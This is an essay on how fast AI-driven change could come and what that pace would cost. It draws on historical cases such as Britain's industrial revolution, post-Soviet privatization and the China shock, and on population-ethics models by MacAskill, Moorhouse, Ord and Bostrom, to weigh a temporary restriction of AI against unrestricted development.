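In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months after starting its atomic bomb project. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

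A century of technological change in a decade would be unfamiliar because people wouldn't think or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

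MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers. New ideas get harder to find, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten million-fold, far more than required. But the allowance for experiments is a guess, and more thinking cannot shorten a ten-year drug trial to one year.

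The forecast is also an average across all fields. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and drug development much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world could make a century of progress in a decade with no advance in medicine. People might therefore have to cope with automated offices and swarms of armed drones years before they got the cures they wanted AI for.

Both argue that fast progress leaves less time to prepare, so people should start now. Neither claims that it would be worse overall than slow progress. The stronger claim, that pace alone can make an otherwise welcome change unwelcome, needs evidence from places where change came quickly.

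### Britain's early industrial decades

Britain's industrial revolution eventually made nearly everyone richer, but workers waited a long time for their share. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) compares estimates of output per worker with an index of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). He named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeats the comparison with newer data and finds a smaller gap.

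| Period | Estimate | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Allen | +46% | +12% |
| 1770–1840 | Crafts | +44% | +27% |
| 1840–1900 | Allen | +90% | +123% |

Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy. The new machines were of little use without factories, and factory workers needed houses and streets, so the demand for capital jumped and the rate of profit doubled. Owners invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 they had built enough for wages to rise along with output. When Allen removed population growth from his simulation, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the stagnant wages to population growth.

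Economists still disagree about how bad the pause was. In *Unreal wages*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that historians have underestimated incomes in this period by relying on day rates without knowing how many days people worked. According to Crafts, their series shows real wages rising by 35% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts also denies that owners gained at workers' expense. In his figures, labor's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 59% in 1840, and the growing share of profits came out of landowners' rents.

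Crafts argues that the economy wasn't changing fast. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. Only some trades changed quickly, but a slow average can hide very fast change for the people in them. Handloom weavers working at home earned 276 pence a week in 1805, after machines had made thread cheap, and 75 pence by 1830, after machines could also weave.

In Allen's model, wages caught up once there was enough capital. Robots might build factories much faster than Victorian savers could pay for them, so a pause of 60 years might shrink to six. That is an argument for speed, but workers were also waiting for legal protection and the vote, which faster factory building wouldn't have brought much sooner. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819 but didn't appoint inspectors to enforce such limits until 1833, and many working men in the towns got the vote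 only in 1867.

### Deaths after the Soviet Union

Russia changed much faster. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the government lifted controls on most prices within weeks and transferred thousands of state firms to private owners within about two years. Men's life expectancy fell from about 64 in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, an unusually large drop for a country at peace.

David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-communist Mortality Crisis*, asked whether fast privatization was partly responsible for the rise in deaths after communism. They studied deaths among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. After allowing for price reforms, changes in income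 and other differences, they found that mass privatization was associated with a 12.8% rise in these men's death rates. It was also associated with higher male unemployment. The link with deaths faded where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organization, such as a union or a church.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach disputed this in *Did Post-Communist Privatization Increase Mortality?* (2011). They found that the link didn't hold up when they recalculated which countries had privatized and when, allowed the policy a short time to take effect, or accounted for existing trends in each country. They also didn't find more deaths in the Russian regions that privatized more. Another explanation is alcohol. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) showed that Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had saved many lives in the late 1980s, and that its end accounts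 for a large part of the later rise in deaths.

A later study supports the original finding with better data. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) asked people in 30 single-industry Russian towns about the deaths of their relatives. After adjustment for drinking, smoking and poverty, working-age men were 13% more likely to die in towns that privatized fast than in towns that privatized slowly, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 26%. The towns may still have differed in ways the interviews missed. Fast privatization probably caused some deaths, but it can't explain most of the collapse.

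Poland's reforms are hard to classify as fast or slow. The country freed most prices almost overnight in 1990 but took years to sell its large state firms, and men's life expectancy was rising again by 1992. Shops can change their prices in a day, but a factory town needs longer to replace an employer that also ran its clinic and housing.

In surveys by the Pew Research Center and its predecessor, 54% of Russians approved of moving to a market economy in 1991, but only 38% did in 2019. In Poland, 85% approved in 2019. Russian support was therefore higher before the change than after it, the opposite of what happened with IVF, even though hundreds of millions of people in the West already lived in market economies. Corruption and the loss of an empire must explain some of the disappointment, so the surveys can't show how much of it came from the speed of the change.

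### American towns and Chinese imports

The best evidence on fast economic change comes from the United States, where imports from China grew very rapidly after about 1990. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which happened to specialize in goods that China began exporting, such as furniture. American demand also affects imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise caused by changes within China. For every $1,000 of extra imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese competition explained roughly a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period.

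Economists had generally expected displaced workers to move or find other work within a few years. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the growth in import competition had leveled off by 2010, but employment rates and incomes were still lower in the affected places in 2019. Their later study with two colleagues, *Places Versus People* (2025), followed individual workers. The total number of jobs in these places recovered after 2010, but mostly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail, an adjustment the researchers call "generational". Few former factory workers moved into those jobs, and on the whole they never fully recovered their lost earnings.

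Nicholas Bloom and colleagues give a more favorable account in *The China Shock Revisited* (2024). They found that many firms closed their manufacturing operations and expanded in research, management or wholesale, so well-educated areas replaced much of what they lost, though less educated areas in the Midwest and the South mostly didn't. Comparing places also can't show whether the whole country gained or lost, because cheaper goods benefit people everywhere. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) estimate that the United States gained by about 0.2% overall, although this was little use to a 50-year-old furniture maker in North Carolina.

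### Why pace matters

Retirement helps explain why the same change can be easy at one speed and painful at another. Suppose people in some occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so that 2.5% of them retire each year. If the occupation loses half its jobs over 20 years, retirements cover the whole loss and nobody has to leave early, though young people must find something else to do. If it loses the same half in five years, only 12.5% of the original workers retire in that time, and another 37.5% must start again in mid-career.

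Americans left farming at closer to the slower speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that 90% of them lived on farms 250 years ago, and that farming now employs only a few percent. By contrast, he predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He expects it to affect law, finance and consulting together, so a junior lawyer couldn't simply become a junior banker, and to be good at many of the new jobs that growth created. Some firms will adopt AI slowly, but he thinks this will "merely buy us time". More time would help, but the retirement example requires 20 years rather than two.

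Speed also lets mistakes spread before anyone discovers them. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then teenagers or young adults. AI might find a problem like this sooner, by testing the drug on cells or in simulations. If it didn't, the harm would still not appear until the daughters grew up, 15 or 20 years later. At the ordinary rate of invention, a few similar drugs might come into use during that time. At ten times that rate, there would be ten times as many, and doctors would find it much harder to work out which one had caused the harm.

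Values also take time to change, and the generational turnover that probably helped IVF gain acceptance can't go far in ten years. People would also have trouble judging each change separately. Americans could decide what they thought of the contraceptive pill because much of the rest of life stayed the same while they got used to it. If the pill, the internet and the end of office work had all arrived between 1960 and 1966, someone who felt miserable in 1970 might not have known what to blame. If people later approved, they would be approving of the decade as a whole, which would be poor evidence about any one change.

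### The people who can't wait

People also die when progress is slow. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. In the same essay he argues for slowing the development of AI, so he doesn't think such deaths are a decisive reason to go fast.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and Amodei says that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If the number of deaths fell at that rate for a century, about 434 million people would die of cancer in that time. If AI made the same century of progress in ten years and nothing improved after that, about 167 million would die of it over the same hundred years, roughly 267 million fewer. This assumes that the population stays the same size and age. Many of the people spared would later die of something else, but they would often gain years of life.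 No estimate of the harm done by Chinese imports or by Russian privatization comes near that number.

The cures and the upheaval mostly don't have to come together, so the comparison doesn't justify rushing everything. The Covid-19 vaccines took nine months to approve, against the usual several years, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that vaccination prevented at least 14 million deaths in its first year. There were bitter arguments about compulsory vaccination, but people who took the vaccine didn't need a new skill or a new way to earn a living. They mostly wanted their 2019 lives back, and a faster vaccine would have returned them sooner. The speed was possible partly because scientists had been working on the technology for decades and large trials could show within months whether it worked.

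A cancer cure would return most patients to a familiar life. Doctors would have to retrain and some drug companies would go bankrupt, but a patient who recovered could be back at work three months later.

The end of paid work is at the other extreme. Schools prepare children for jobs, governments tax wages, and many adults find their friends and their standing in the community through work. All of that would have to change, and Amodei himself says a new economic order would need "lots of iteration and experimentation". A government can pay everyone in a town an income for three years and measure what they do with it. But it would have to wait for the town's babies to become adults to learn how people turn out if they grow up never expecting to work.

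## A common-sense utopia and how much of the possible value it holds

If society gets through all these changes well, however long it takes, the result might be the kind of world that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). A hundred billion very happy people are alive at any time, living on Earth or in space as they prefer. They can do almost anything that doesn't hurt others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Science advances safely, groups settle conflicts by bargaining, wild nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

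Parts of this world are unfamiliar, since it has about twelve times as many people as today and some live off Earth. But people can judge nearly all of it by values they already hold. It is probably about the best that an outcome-conservative AI could deliver, so its share of the achievable value is a generous estimate of s in the break-even formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this share could be tiny, though most people would probably guess that it is high.

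### Putting a number on a future

They measure value with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0. The "best feasible future" has a value of 1, and is better than all but one in 10,000 of the ways things could go. Any other future has a value of p if it is as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance that humanity soon dies out.

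MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it is worth more than 0.9. These thresholds are only labels, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as big a gain as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

This definition makes a low score for common-sense utopia very hard to believe. If it were worth 0.0001, a one in 5,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than having the utopia for certain. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), the two philosophers' own summary of the essay, they admit their intuitions strongly favor a guaranteed utopia even over a 10% chance of the best future, but conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. They don't say anyone should take such a gamble, though. Someone can think one prospect is better than another and also that it would be very wrong to risk everyone's lives for the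 better one.

### Astronomical waste

Much of the case for a low score rests on an argument about scale that Nick Bostrom made famous in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that advanced technology could support about 10¹⁰ people around an average star, or 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean roughly 30 trillion fewer lives. The loss would be far larger if the people were digital.

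By Bostrom's figures, the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia are a trillionth of the population that one supercluster could hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, containing about 10²² stars in total. If value is proportional to the number of happy people, then even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

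Bostrom concluded that, rather than hurry, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years. The scale of the possible value is therefore a strong objection to a permanent restriction but a very weak one to a restriction that lasts a century.

The argument also depends on counting people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, a possible person who is never born loses nothing, so an empty galaxy isn't a waste. Bostrom pointed out that the speed of technological progress matters more on such a view, because people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit from it.

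### How one flaw could lose most of the value

Even a huge civilization of free and happy people might miss most of the achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single mistake could cause this, and that the people living with it might never notice.

A civilization could have the wrong number of people. Suppose its resources can support either a trillion people with a wellbeing of 3 each or 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is three times as good, at 3 trillion against 1 trillion. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus a fixed critical level. If that level is 5, the larger population totals minus 2 trillion and the smaller one 0.95 trillion. People who are glad to be alive in either world would have no obvious reason to suspect that its population is the wrong size.

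Mistakes about digital minds, such as owning them or letting them take control of society, could also lose much of the possible value. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work.

A society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only experiences matter, some add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others think it matters whether people get what they want. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because health, money and education improve lives according to all of them. But the theories could diverge sharply in a civilization that can design new minds. It might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss and do nothing else, which would be nearly ideal if only experiences matter, but nearly worthless if a good life also requires knowledge and friendship.

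A common-sense utopia would also have to settle who gets the stars. If the first to arrive can keep them, a few people may end up owning almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and trade is difficult, many of the stars may go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would rather leave other planets alone, while others would see every barren planet as a lost chance for life.

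Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why utopia seems closer than it is. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, and then raise their standards once they have it. People might judge whole societies the same way.

These examples show clearly that moral views disagree about vast futures. They are weaker evidence that any particular future would lose most of its value, because each supposed flaw is a flaw only on some views. The bliss machines are a catastrophe on some views and a triumph on others, and these views can't all be right.

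### Five factors multiplied together

To show how one flaw could do so much damage, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product. In their toy model, there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each is independent of the others:

value = f1 × f2 × f3 × f4 × f5

A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only 0.066. A future that scores 0.74 on all five is worth 0.22, more than three times as much.

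The average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The toy model takes the best feasible future to be the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48, so a mostly-great future has to reach 0.24. The chance that the product of five factors is above x is

1 − x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x

For x = 0.24, L is about 1.43 and the chance is about 1.5%. About one future in 560 reaches 90% of the top value. The essay's formal definition instead sets the top value at the 99.99th percentile, which raises it to about 0.64, and 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

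The result depends heavily on the number of factors:

| Factors | Average value | Top value (99.9th percentile) | Futures that reach half the top value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

It also depends on the factors being independent, which seems unlikely. A society that is wise about digital minds is probably wiser than average about population and suffering too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse similarly notes in the comments on the summary that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future, even if none of them improves on average.

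Another questionable assumption is that total failure on each factor is as likely as success. If a decent society scored at least 0.5 on every factor, about 14% of futures would reach half the top value, and the average future would get about a third of it. These results are much less gloomy, although most futures would still fall well short of the top value.

### What the toy model means for a restricted AI

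The break-even formula assumes that an unrestricted AI delivers all of the achievable value unless it causes a catastrophe. That is far too optimistic if the best futures are so hard to reach. In the five-factor model, an average future has only 6.5% of the top value. If an unrestricted AI did no better, the break-even share for risks of 1% and 25% would fall from 76% to about 5%, and a common-sense utopia might well be worth more than that.

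Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, raised a related problem in the comments on the summary. If value depends on a great many factors, people who fix a few will still get the rest wrong and achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are 100 factors but may not be if there are five.

A reader made the practical version of this argument in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions about the series. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for the best future to a voyage to a small island. The reader asked why, if the ship will probably miss the island anyway, it shouldn't aim for somewhere very good that is easier to find.

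This defense of restriction has two limits. First, the toy model describes futures in which nobody tries especially hard to find out what is best and bring it about. An AI that succeeded at this would get much more than 6.5%. Second, if value grows in proportion to scale, a society that used 10²² stars at a millionth of the ideal efficiency would still create 10¹⁶ times as much value as a perfect society around one star.

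### Easygoing and fussy views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best one, and fussy if very few do, perhaps under 1%. Both definitions assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They mainly divide views by whether value can grow without limit (unbounded) or not (bounded).

The most plausible unbounded views are roughly linear, meaning twice the resources can produce twice the value. On these views, a future must be vast to hold most of the possible value, as Bostrom's figures show, and people probably must also use its resources in a particular way. Some arrangement of matter, perhaps a kind of mind nobody has imagined, may produce far more value per star than almost anything else. If so, a civilization that filled its stars with almost anything else would miss out on most of the value it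 could have produced.

The evidence for such extreme differences is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect him of exaggerating. People's memories of intensity are a poor guide to what unknown minds could feel. But the range of possible minds is enormous, and it would be surprising if human brains were among those capable of the most intense experiences.

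On bounded views, where value has an upper limit, a common-sense utopia seems to achieve more of what is possible than it does on linear views, but much depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Value rises almost in a straight line over so small a range, so in practice such a view is as demanding as a linear one.

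An easygoing view therefore has to limit the value that humanity itself adds, and set the limit low enough that one good solar system reaches most of it. The result still depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose one solar system of happy people reaches 80% of the upper limit. If the view sets separate, equal limits on goods and bads, one solar system of misery reaches 80% of the lower limit. A civilization spread across 10²² stars, with misery around just one of them, would then be worth about 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 of the upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this view fussy because it requires a civilization with almost no suffering. But it is rather favorable to a restricted AI, since a small world with very little suffering would score close to 0.8.

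The alternative is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the limit to the result. This is the clearest case of an easygoing view, but it has a strange consequence. If happiness and misery exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value of the entire future from 0 to 0.8.

In the comments on the summary, a reader suggested a fix: multiply people's average wellbeing by a function of population that rises more and more slowly. One extra happy solar system then barely changes the average. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look good, because it limits how good the future can be but not how bad.

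MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are implausible and make up a narrow slice of the possibilities. Their objections to these views are serious, but the narrowness of the slice is weak evidence against them. There are many more ways to write down a fussy value function than an easygoing one, just as there are many more wrong answers to a sum than right ones. Linear views have serious problems too. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

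### Variety as a source of value

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill tries to avoid that kind of gamble without making utopia easy. He arranges all possible kinds of experience by similarity, like colors on a wheel. Each good experience adds value to a world, but it adds less when the world already contains many similar ones. A universe full of copies of one excellent life is therefore worse than one with many different excellent lives.

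In a toy version, the wheel has nine cells, and the brightness of each is x / (x + 1), where x is the amount of good experience that reaches it. Endless copies of one life can light up at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can approach 9. Because value has an upper limit, a small enough chance of a wonderful outcome can't outweigh a guaranteed good one.

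A bounded view probably doesn't help the case for restriction, because it can still leave most value outside familiar conditions. In the full version, each experience lights up only a very small part of the wheel. Common-sense utopia has many cultures, but its people presumably have mostly human experiences. If those experiences cover only a small part of what is possible, most of the wheel stays dark however happy people are.

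### Uncertainty about which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who gives equal weight to three of them. The numbers are illustrative:

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
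| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is about 0.53. That is enough to justify restriction if the unrestricted AI has a risk of catastrophe above about 47%, but not if the risk is 25%. For the average to pass 0.76, someone would have to be about 95% confident that one of the two bounded views is right.

However, the average depends on an arbitrary choice to set the gap between extinction and the best future at 1 on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was far larger than they had thought, which made the best possible future more than a billion times better on the unbounded view. If people had kept the value of that future fixed at 1, everything of a known size would have fallen to less than a billionth of its former value on that view, and they would have had to almost ignore the view from then on. It would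 be absurd to give a moral view less weight because the universe turned out to be big.

Other ways of comparing the views can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With the numbers in the table, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, almost entirely because of the −10,000. If the views are instead rescaled so that outcomes typically vary by the same amount under each, the two options score nearly the same. A third method, which compares the views in pairs based on the values they seem to share, clearly favors the ambitious option.

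Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give unbounded views more influence over choices among good futures. They also mention the possible reply that the stakes are highest on unbounded views in worlds where even greater or infinite value is possible, so these views should perhaps have little influence in ours. There is no generally accepted way to settle this.

### Futures worse than extinction

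The toy model has no negative values, so its worst possible future is worth zero. But a civilization that spread factory farming or the torture of digital minds across the galaxy would be much worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep their argument focused, and that they don't think these futures are unlikely enough to ignore.

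Counting futures worse than extinction strengthens the case for restricting AI. Suppose an unrestricted AI has a 75% chance of producing the best future, a 20% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of producing a future as bad as the best one is good. This last possibility lowers the AI's expected value from 0.75 to 0.70 and the break-even share from 76% to about 71%. If the bad future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, the expected value is 0.25 and the break-even share is about 25%. These figures assume that the restricted AI can't produce such a future, which is plausible for suffering on a galactic scale but less so for familiar cruelties like factory farming.

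### Views that don't rank futures

The method of gambles works only for someone who can compare any two futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume this, along with some standard conditions that keep the comparisons consistent, and acknowledge that the assumption is substantial. A person can reasonably think that a small society of monks and a galaxy of ecstatic machines are too different for either to be better or for the two to be equally good.

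*Population ethics without axiology* goes further and denies that anything is valuable in itself. It holds that things matter only because they matter to someone, so ethics is about people's interests and goals. This gives fairly clear guidance when the population is fixed, but the guidance becomes ambiguous when people decide whom to create, because they are also deciding how many interests there will be and of what kinds. On such a view, no one can say what share of the possible value a common-sense utopia holds. A restricted AI could still be wrong to deny existing people something they want, but leaving galaxies unused would not in itself be a waste.

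### Judging what nobody has seen

The most important objection for outcome-conservative AI is that the low scores depend on judgments about extreme cases nobody has experienced, such as bliss machines and galactic populations. The argument for restriction warns against such judgments. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that thinking clearly about the value of the future is very hard, and that biases have more influence when experience can't correct them.

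Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* develops this objection in a reply to the Saturation View. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting through "experiments in living", so a theorist can't calculate the best future from present intuitions. MacAskill says he chose the mathematical structure of his view because it gives the results he wants. A formula chosen this way can make intuitions more consistent, but it can't show whether they are right about lives nobody has lived.

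This is an equally good reason to distrust the figures of 0.0001 and 0.8, since nobody can say how close a common-sense utopia comes to the best future without some idea of what the best future is like. Mill's argument also counts against a permanent restriction, because people can't experiment with new ways of living if an AI rules them all out. It seems wrong to risk extinction now for a mostly theoretical payoff, and also wrong to decide now that people can never explore unfamiliar futures.

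A common-sense utopia could be a happy place even if it held only a small share of the possible value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that a world worth one part in 100,000 of the best future could still be wildly better than today's, and that its joys would be entirely real. He also describes a "humanity forever" view, held by some people, that a great future must keep recognizably human values. If they are right, familiar conditions may hold most of what matters.

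### Shares by moral view

The shares below are rough, and several depend on the illustrative 0.8. The range for the person-affecting view assumes a healthy 40-year-old who could live to 120 under familiar conditions. Those 80 years are 73% of the person's remaining life if they could otherwise live to 150, and 8% if they could otherwise live another 1,000 years. The break-even share of 76% follows from risks of 1% and 25%.

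| Moral view | Rough share of value within familiar conditions | Passes 76%? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view and other linear views | 0.01% or far less | No |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | About the same as linear views | No |
| Saturation View | Small, if human experience is a small part of what is possible | Probably not |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, bads subtracted first | About 80% | Yes, narrowly |
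| Low limits on goods and bads separately | Just under 80%, if there is almost no suffering | Borderline |
| Person-affecting view | 8% to 73%, or more if very late years are worth less | Only if very long lives add little |
| "Humanity forever" | Most of it | Probably |
| Equal weight on the three views in the earlier table | About 53% | No |
| Views that don't rank all futures | No meaningful figure | The formula doesn't apply |

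## Taking familiar gains first and deferring radical change

The views that fail the 76% test do so mainly because the formula treats a restriction as permanent. A temporary restriction would give up much less. People could use AI now for gains they already endorse, such as malaria vaccines and an end to extreme poverty, and avoid irreversible steps. They could decide later whether to stop aging, redesign their minds or settle other galaxies.

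### A delay instead of a loss

People who care about the value of the whole future should regard the loss from such a wait as small. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, and Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that this loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential annually. Waiting 10,000 years would lose about two parts in a million. On total and other linear views, a permanent restriction could forfeit more than 99.99% of it.

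This works only if people eventually get the rest. Suppose familiar conditions hold 1% of the achievable value, and q is the chance that a restricted world that avoids an early catastrophe goes on to achieve the other 99%. The restricted AI's expected share is then

s = q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

If the restricted AI carries a 1% risk and the unrestricted AI a 25% risk, the restricted AI is the better bet when q, the chance that the wait ends well, is above about 76%. Someone with this view would almost always choose the unrestricted AI if the restriction could never end. If the restriction is temporary, they have a reason to accept it, provided the wait is likely to end well.

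### The long reflection

The best-known plan for such a wait is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. *What is existential security*, a summary of part of Ord's book, quotes his strategy for humanity, which is to reach existential security first, then hold the long reflection, and only then start achieving our potential.

An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Existential security means that this risk "is low and stays low". Ord explains that a low risk isn't enough, because at a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

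During the reflection, people would try to work out what is worth doing with the universe before committing themselves. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill once mentioned.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) objects that people need more than time to think. They are bad at philosophy and don't realize it, they care a lot about status, and flattery or a plausible argument can badly mislead them. Dai wants humanity to correct these flaws before it builds extremely powerful technology, and isn't sure it will succeed.

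Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks of the long reflection as continuing the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. He would be cautious about formalizing it and would include in it the science needed to understand what is possible.

Ord and Dai may still disagree about whether security or reflection comes first. Ord's book puts security first. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has mostly finished correcting itself, because flawed people might stop too early or settle permanently on a wrong answer. If so, nobody can complete the first phase of Ord's plan before the second.

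### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future." A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people can recognize a society that is well placed to choose its future without knowing which future it should choose.

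His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. People would also need to keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and argue in ways that let better ideas win over time. The arrangements that made this possible would have to be hard to overturn.

The long reflection, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices, is one possible viatopia, but there may be others. Viatopia is a condition that a society can be in while it changes. It might let some communities try very new ways of life while others watched, as long as the experiments didn't close off everyone else's options.

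MacAskill distinguishes aiming for viatopia from aiming for a fixed utopia, since earlier generations' utopias often look dreadful to their descendants. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is inadequate, because superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, would bring many huge problems at once. He asks whether society should speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser. Viatopia doesn't settle this, because it includes both abundance and low risk. It is also hard to tell whether a society is on track for a future that nobody can describe.

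### The price for people alive now

People who are dying can't wait for centuries of reflection. About 62 million people die every year. In 2003, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay to make the future slightly safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people who already exist and reaches a very different answer.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone's risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

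(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also gives limits for cases in which life after a successful launch is better as well as longer:

| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

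The case for haste therefore depends heavily on whether the gains include ending aging, which nobody yet knows how to do. A huge improvement in the quality of life could also strengthen the case. Ordinary prosperity might make life twice as good for someone living on $3 a day, but it is hard to imagine a familiar life ten times as good as a comfortable one.

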